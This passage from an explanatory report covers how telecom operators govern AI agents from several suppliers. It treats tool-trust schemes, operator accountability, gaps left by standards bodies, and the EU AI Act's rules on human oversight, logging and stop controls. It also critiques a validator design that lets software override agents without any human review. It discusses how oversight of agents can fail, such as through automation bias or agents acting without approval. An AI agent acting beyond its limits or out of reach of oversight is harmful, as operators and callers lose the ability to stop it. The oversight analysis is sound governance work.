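This defines what each state allows, but not how much evidence a supplier needs to change it. A supplier with loose thresholds can still label a poor tool as trusted. The paper acknowledges that suppliers have reasons to exaggerate competitors' faults and play down their own. The logs it describes could later expose such distortions, but it leaves signed evidence and the detection of manipulation to future work. Until then, the operator can compare a supplier's claims with its own measurements of network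 performance.

Some suppliers may not take part. The design treats their tools as if they were still learning, so they may be allowed to change the network under close observation. An operator can set a stricter default, such as giving unknown tools read-only access to data.

### What the simulation of tool trust shows

Sharma and colleagues simulated three suppliers with 15 agents and 30 tools. They compared a common standard with three other arrangements.

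| Arrangement | Services affected before containment, on average |
|---|---|
| No trust system | 7.71 |
| Each supplier tracks its own tools | 3.82 |
| The same, with direct links between suppliers | 3.24 |
| Common standard | 3.01 |

Most of the benefit comes from having any trust system, and the common standard does only 7% better than direct links. The standard's more convincing advantage is that it needs fewer integrations. Direct links between n suppliers require n(n − 1)/2 integrations, so ten suppliers would need 45. With a common standard, each supplier builds one interface, or ten in all.

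The paper also reports that the standard cuts detection time from three hours to 55 milliseconds, but both figures are assumptions that the researchers put into the simulation. The 55 milliseconds is the sum of the averages of three short delays, and three hours is the average time for an operator without a trust system to notice the problem. The result therefore does not show how quickly a real network would react.

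The counts of affected services are also hard to interpret. The paper says they reflect how often agents call a faulty tool before anyone detects the fault. At the assumed rate of two calls a minute, three hours would produce about 360 calls, not 7.71. The ranking of the four arrangements is plausible, but the size of the differences is doubtful.

The example also assumes that an agent stops using the tool as soon as the tool becomes "monitored", although a monitored tool can still do everything. An operator would have to add this stricter rule itself to contain the fault as quickly as in the example.

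In another test, the system had to warn about tools that depend on a faulty one. It flagged 92% of the affected tools, but 32% of its warnings concerned healthy tools. The paper gives contradictory advice on setting the damping factor, which determines how much of a penalty passes to the next tool. For safety-critical services, it recommends a low value in one part and 0.7 to 0.9, the highest range, in another. The researchers also built a working prototype and confirmed that it follows the rules for changing states, but they haven't tried it on an operator's network.

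### Who answers for the result

If the change at the station goes wrong and callers lose their signal, the three suppliers can defend themselves with claims that might all be true. Supplier A can say that its agent only passed on the engineer's request, supplier B that its diagnosis was reasonable, and supplier C that its agent did what the others asked.

The NGMN Alliance avoids this dispute by holding the operator accountable for whatever its agents do. Sharma and colleagues, who work for an equipment maker, give the operator a similar role in their design, since the operator sets the thresholds and decides when a restricted tool may return to use.

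It makes sense to hold the operator responsible for what its suppliers' agents do, because it chose the suppliers, decided how their agents may work together and sells the service to the public. It is also the only party that can see the whole network. A customer who has lost service shouldn't have to find out which company's agent caused the outage. Suppliers benefit too, because this arrangement leaves much of the risk with the operator.

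An operator can be accountable for software that it can't control. In *Operator-Controlled 6G*, Soldani (2026) argues that operators run networks on platforms they can't modify, with AI they can't audit. To change how the network behaves, they often have to ask a supplier and may wait years for a new release.

Long supply chains make this worse. Supplier C might rent its language model from a fourth company, which runs it in a fifth company's data centre. If the fourth company updates the model overnight, the power-control agent may behave differently the next morning. The operator has no contract with that company and might never hear about the update.

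The operator may also be unable to reconstruct what happened. If four companies each kept complete records of 95% of incidents, and the gaps in their records were unrelated, the operator would have a full account of only 81% of incidents (0.95⁴). It would still be responsible for the rest, without being able to show what went wrong.

Soldani wants operators to own the control plane, which he defines as the software that sets policy, enforces service guarantees and directs automation. They would share some other parts of the network with partners and buy the rest as standard products. He cites his employer, Rakuten Mobile, as proof that the approach is feasible, because it passed 10 million subscribers in 2025 and reported its first full-year profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

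These figures show that such a network can succeed commercially, but not that its operator can trace or prevent an agent's mistakes. Rakuten Mobile also has an affiliate, Rakuten Symphony, that controls its software stack. Symphony sells its platform to other operators, but for them it would be one more supplier.

Holding the operator accountable is therefore fair to customers, but it works only if suppliers also have duties. The alliance asks suppliers to provide verifiable evidence of how their agents behave and to support the operator's governance. A contract could require them to announce model updates in advance, keep logs for a fixed period, help reverse harmful changes and impose the same terms on their subcontractors.

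A small operator may not have the bargaining power to obtain such terms, and enforcing them against a distant subcontractor would be slow. Refusing network access is faster. If supplier C's agent can't identify the model version it is running, the operator's system can reject its commands until it does.

### What the standards bodies cover

Contracts would be easier to write if they could refer to a common standard, and several organisations are working on parts of one. The next table combines assessments by the NGMN Alliance and by Sharma and colleagues.

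| Body | What it covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 3GPP | Autonomy levels, goals that software can read, closed loops and access to network functions | A shared record of how far to trust an agent's tools, and autonomy across domains without human oversight |
| O-RAN Alliance | Open radio interfaces, and the testing and monitoring of AI models | A standard way to share trust assessments with other systems |
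| ETSI | Closed loops across domains and attacks on them | Rules for how agents should be built and should interact |
| TM Forum | Autonomy levels, designs for groups of agents, a telecom protocol for agents and security guides | Detailed application to each part of the network |
| IETF | Early work on agents' identity and on carrying their messages over the internet | Finished standards |

The IETF is exploring how to extend existing login and identity systems to AI agents. In June 2026 it approved an exploratory meeting on communication between agents, which may lead to a formal working group. The alliance thinks the IETF needs to take account of other bodies' existing work.

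Most existing controls decide whether a program may make a request. 3GPP's framework for access to network functions, for example, does this but doesn't track whether the program's answers remain reliable. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used way to connect agents to tools, leaves authorisation to other systems.

ITU's *Concepts and principles of trust for autonomous networks including IMT-2020 and beyond* (2025) sets out basic principles for establishing and maintaining trust. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, closed the first stage of the document to changes in November 2021, before today's language-model agents existed.

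The alliance's main concern is fragmentation. The Linux Foundation, an open-source organization, hosts both A2A, a general protocol for agents, and a separate project on how agents find and identify each other. TM Forum has its own telecom version of A2A. These efforts could produce different ways of describing an agent's skills and requests. A program that translated between them might keep the instruction "lower the power of cell 12" but lose the limit "by up to 3 decibels".

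The alliance also finds no standard way for agents to share information about the state of the network. For example, supplier A's agent might have a record that a field crew has switched off cell 13, while supplier C's agent does not. Supplier C's agent could then lower cell 12's power, which it has permission to do, and leave callers without coverage.

To close these gaps, the alliance proposes a shared list of unsolved problems, events where suppliers test their agents together, and common rules for issuing, checking and revoking agents' credentials. It cautions that its survey is incomplete and that some of the gaps may already be closed.

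An operator can issue its own identities and permissions to every supplier's agents without waiting for all these bodies to agree, and it can send all the agents' commands through one gateway that it controls. That would settle which agent may change cell 12 and by how much, but suppliers would have to adapt their agents to each operator's gateway.

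## What the law requires of human oversight

An operator can choose which agents may change its network, but the law limits how it can arrange human oversight of them. The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its oversight duties apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk, so an operator first has to work out whether its agents qualify.

### When a network agent counts as high-risk

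Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas. The critical infrastructure area covers AI that acts as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, among other sectors.

*Article 3*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy of the amended text, defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure or malfunction would endanger them. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the second condition can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. The energy-saving agent is an example, since its purpose is to save electricity but it could leave an area unable to make emergency calls.

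The EU amended the definition in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its recitals, a system has no safety function if it serves only purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. Most network agents would therefore seem not to meet the purpose test. However, the amendment clarified only that test, and the Act still contains the test based on failure.

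The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are narrower. For critical infrastructure, the test is whether the AI directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity against risks that could physically harm people or property. A system counts as a safety component only if it performs one of six safety functions, such as detecting a dangerous situation or supervising another safety system. The example from digital infrastructure is AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Under the draft, AI for trouble tickets, network optimisation and load prediction is not high-risk.

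The next table applies both readings to three kinds of agent. The results are an interpretation, and no court has ruled on them.

| Agent | Is its purpose safety? | Could its failure endanger people? | Likely result under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-saving | No | Yes, if it switches off the only emergency cell | Not high-risk, because it optimises the network |
| Fault-repair | Usually not, because it restores service | Yes, if a wrong repair blocks emergency calls | Not high-risk, unless it also guards against physical dangers such as overheating equipment |
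| Advisory | Usually not | Yes, if engineers act on bad advice | Not high-risk if it handles tickets or explains maintenance guides |

The draft is hard to reconcile with the wording of the Act. Switching off the last emergency cell damages no equipment, so under the Commission's approach the energy-saving agent protects nothing physical and is not covered. Yet its malfunction endangers people. Under the draft, readers should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, and the emergency cell has no backup.

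The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, before the EU amended the definition, so the final version may differ. It won't be binding. The general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, an article by the software vendor Secure Privacy, says that national authorities will start from the guidelines and that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

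Sharma writes that telecom AI managing critical infrastructure is "likely high-risk". The failure test supports this classification, but the draft guidelines suggest that most of the agents he describes are not high-risk. An operator whose agent can remove emergency coverage should still design the agent to meet the oversight rules, because it needs functions such as a safe stop whatever its legal class.

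### Approval, delegation and the operator's status

In the European Commission's reading, whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and human oversight is a duty that follows from that classification. Adding a human approver therefore doesn't take an agent out of the high-risk class, even if the agent only advises and an engineer makes the final decision.

The Act exempts some systems on the list that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. An agent that sorts alarms by date for an otherwise high-risk system might qualify. An agent that selects the repair for an engineer to approve would be less likely to qualify, because its output influences the engineer's decision.

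Dividing the work among several agents doesn't avoid the rules either. The draft treats agents as one system if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. For example, if a domain agent watches for overheating batteries at radio sites and a supervisory agent decides when to cut their power, the operator would have to assess the two together.

A validator that blocks commands dangerous to callers has a purpose much closer to safety than that of the energy-saving agent it checks. If this guardrail is an AI model, it might count as a safety component under the wording of the Act even if the agent doesn't. But the draft guidelines would probably exclude it, again because lost coverage isn't physical damage to the infrastructure.

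The draft also limits the high-risk class to operators that an EU country has designated as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Providers of public communications networks are eligible for designation. A supplier may not know whether its customer has been designated, but the operator can require a compliant system in its purchasing terms without revealing its status.

The Act determines a system's intended purpose partly from the supplier's sales materials, so a supplier that advertises its repair agent as protecting emergency calls would find it harder to argue that the agent has no safety function.

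### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, which would include a network agent that is a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028. This could include AI built into radio equipment, if the AI is a safety component and the equipment needs an outside conformity assessment.

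The EU attributed the extension to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed and don't depend on when the standards appear, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, reports the first harmonised standard for the Act. The standard covers suppliers' quality management, so following it creates no presumption that an agent meets the rules on human oversight.

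Agents already in use may stay exempt from these duties for longer. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. In theory, an operator could install an agent in 2029 that uses a 2027 design and is exempt from all these duties.

A significant change to the design ends this exemption. The recital that explains the rule gives no test for "significant", so it is unclear whether replacing an agent's language model would count. The rule could therefore discourage suppliers from improving an old agent, although few could leave one unchanged for years while the network changes.

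Suppliers and operators of any class of agent must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking into account the staff's knowledge and the context in which they use the system. For a control room, this would reasonably include training engineers on how their agents fail.

### What Article 14 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must be designed with interfaces and other features that let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that the supplier could reasonably foresee.

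Human oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. An agent that adjusts a broadband cell within narrow limits can therefore have lighter oversight than one that reroutes a city's traffic. The supplier may build the measures into the system, or specify measures for the operator to put in place.

Article 14(4) lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in the table are invented.

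| Point | What people must be able to do | Example in a control room |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Engineers know that the agent diagnoses badly when tickets are vague |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Training shows engineers convincing but wrong repair proposals |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | The screen explains what a confidence of 90% has meant in past repairs |
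| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An engineer wakes a cell that the agent has put to sleep |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button blocks new commands and hands sleeping cells to a simple program |

Point (b) requires only awareness of automation bias. Engineers could understand it well and still approve dangerous requests, as most of Anthropic's testers did, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. But the article also requires oversight to be effective, so an operator that knew its reviewers missed most planted errors could hardly rely on them alone.

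Point (e) is stricter than it looks, because simply ending an agent's process may not leave the network in a safe state.

### Whether a person must approve each action

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee, override and stop the system, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. It also provides for people to reverse an output, which makes most sense if some outputs take effect before anyone has reviewed them.

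Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The legislators could have required confirmation before an action for other uses too, but they did so only for this one.

Watching an agent is not always enough, because oversight has to minimise risk and reviewing an irreversible command afterwards can't do that. If an agent could permanently delete the records that let subscribers make calls, a person's approval might be the only measure that suits the risk. For a fast radio control loop, people would instead approve the limits and keep the power to stop the loop. The operator has to justify the choice for each kind of action, much as it would when setting a sound autonomy threshold.

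Approval doesn't prove oversight either. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Commission's Futurium discussion site, distinguishes recording that a review took place from showing what it involved. In its example, a clinician overrides an AI recommendation, and six months later the hospital may be unable to show what the clinician saw, which model version made the recommendation or how confident it was. A log entry that reads "approved at 02:04" would leave a telecom operator with the same problem.

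### Logs and the operator's own duties

Article 12, as reproduced by RGPD, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the supplier monitor the system after sale and the operator monitor it in use. The article doesn't require a record of every reasoning step or every approval.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary software logs fall short of Article 12's requirements when people and AI share the work. The logs may record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors without showing who was responsible for a decision or how they exercised oversight. This is an argument about what the article should mean, and a regulator may accept less. But it fits telecom repairs well. If a supervisory agent passes a task to a radio agent and an engineer edits the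 resulting plan, a list of tool calls won't show why cell 12 lost power.

Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. This is normally the operator. The European Commission's *Article 26* page summarises the main duties, which include following the supplier's instructions, assigning competent people to oversight, monitoring the system and managing its input data. The operator must also tell affected workers and their representatives when it uses a high-risk system in the workplace, so it should formally tell control room staff about such an agent.

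*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It warns that an organisation chart isn't evidence of oversight. A threshold policy can supply the trigger and the escalation route, but the operator must still be able to name who was on duty.

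The operator must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. The duty covers only logs under the operator's control, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. If a supplier runs the agent in its own data centre, the operator may need a contract to secure the rest.

Six months can also be too short. Suppose an engineer loosens a threshold in January, and in October the looser threshold allows the agent to switch off a cell that has since become the only one covering its area. An operator that deleted the January records in July couldn't show who made the change or why. Operators should keep records of threshold changes for as long as the thresholds are in force, and for some time afterwards.

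An operator that finds the system presents a risk must inform the supplier and the authority and stop using the system. According to guidance from VDE, a German electrical engineering association, after a serious incident the operator notifies the supplier first, and then any importer or distributor and the authority.

An incident counts as serious if it directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. If an agent cut off a whole region for three hours and engineers then restored the service, the outage would not meet this criterion. But if someone died because an emergency call failed, even a five-minute outage would count.

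An operator may also have the provider's duties. The Act treats a company as a provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. An operator that builds its own high-risk repair agent would have to design it to meet Articles 12 and 14 and use it as Article 26 requires.

### Whether automatic validation satisfies Article 14

Sharma claims that his framework supports compliance with the Act, and he matches its features to individual articles. For Article 14, he lists three requirements: (a) interpreting the output, (b) overriding it and (c) stopping the system. In the Act, these are points (c), (d) and (e).

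The wrong letters in the mapping matter because they hide two omissions. The mapping leaves out the Act's point (a), on understanding and monitoring the system, and point (b), on automation bias. Both points concern the people who oversee the agent, and a validator can't replace their understanding.

Some of the features he matches to the other points fit better than others. The criticality score and the validators' reasons would help an engineer interpret a proposed command, so they support point (c) if the engineer can see them in time. For point (d), he offers "autonomous override of unsafe outputs", but the Act gives the power to override to natural persons. When two validators block a command, software has overridden other software, and the engineer learns of it from a notification. If the validators wrongly approve a critical command, the design gives nobody a chance to object before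 it runs.

The stop function is even weaker. Sharma cites failsafe modes and a notification with a recommended action, but a notification doesn't stop the system. He criticises the 3GPP switch for turning off a model's whole decision-making function, but that switch is arguably closer to the Act's stop button. It would still need a procedure that leaves the network in a safe state.

He also writes that his log satisfies the transparency requirements of Article 14. A log can help prove that oversight took place, but it can't replace oversight. Logging belongs mainly to Article 12, where his detailed record of scores, verdicts and outcomes would be useful, though it would also need to include what engineers saw and decided.

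A compliant system can still use automatic validation. Human oversight under Article 14 is meant especially for risks that remain after the supplier has met the Act's other requirements, including those on risk management and robustness. Validators can reduce those risks beforehand and send people fewer, clearer cases. To meet Article 14, the operator would still have to add trained engineers, a screen that shows pending and completed commands, a way to overrule a validator's approval or rejection, and a stop control that doesn't depend on the agent.

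### Security and continuity duties without AI

An EU operator has legal duties to keep its network secure and available even if none of its agents is high-risk. The NIS2 Directive of 2022, which EU countries apply through their own laws, covers providers of public communications networks whether or not they use AI. It requires them to manage risks to their systems, with measures for incident handling, business continuity, access control and supply chain security.

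NIS2 requires an operator's management body to approve its security measures and oversee their implementation, and members of that body can be liable for failures. It doesn't require a person to approve each network change. If thresholds and permissions for agents are among the security measures, the management body should approve the policy that sets them. Its members would struggle to defend themselves by saying that a supplier chose the defaults.

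The directive also sets deadlines for reporting significant incidents. An operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification. The definition of an incident includes events that compromise the availability of a service, so an agent's mistake can count even if no attacker was involved. These procedures may change. Arthur Cox reports that EU governments have agreed a position on simplifying the reporting rules.

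The European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 requires EU countries to ensure that providers of voice services take all necessary measures for uninterrupted access to emergency services. That duty gives the hard rule against switching off the last emergency cell a firmer legal basis than the AI Act does, because it applies whether or not the agent is a safety component.

Suppose the energy-saving agent switches off that cell at 02:00, and an emergency call fails at 03:10. The caller suffers serious harm, and engineers discover the cause at 04:00. If the incident is significant under NIS2, the early warning is due by 04:00 the next day and the notification two days after that. If the agent is also high-risk under the AI Act and the new duties apply, the operator must notify the agent's supplier and the authority, and stop using the agent while it presents a risk.

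For both reports, the operator would need to find out quickly which agent sent the command, what limits applied, which validators approved it and whether a person could have stopped it. The operator couldn't wait weeks for several suppliers to compare their logs, so it should keep its own record of every command at the point where it enters the network, along with the policy in force at the time and any human decision.
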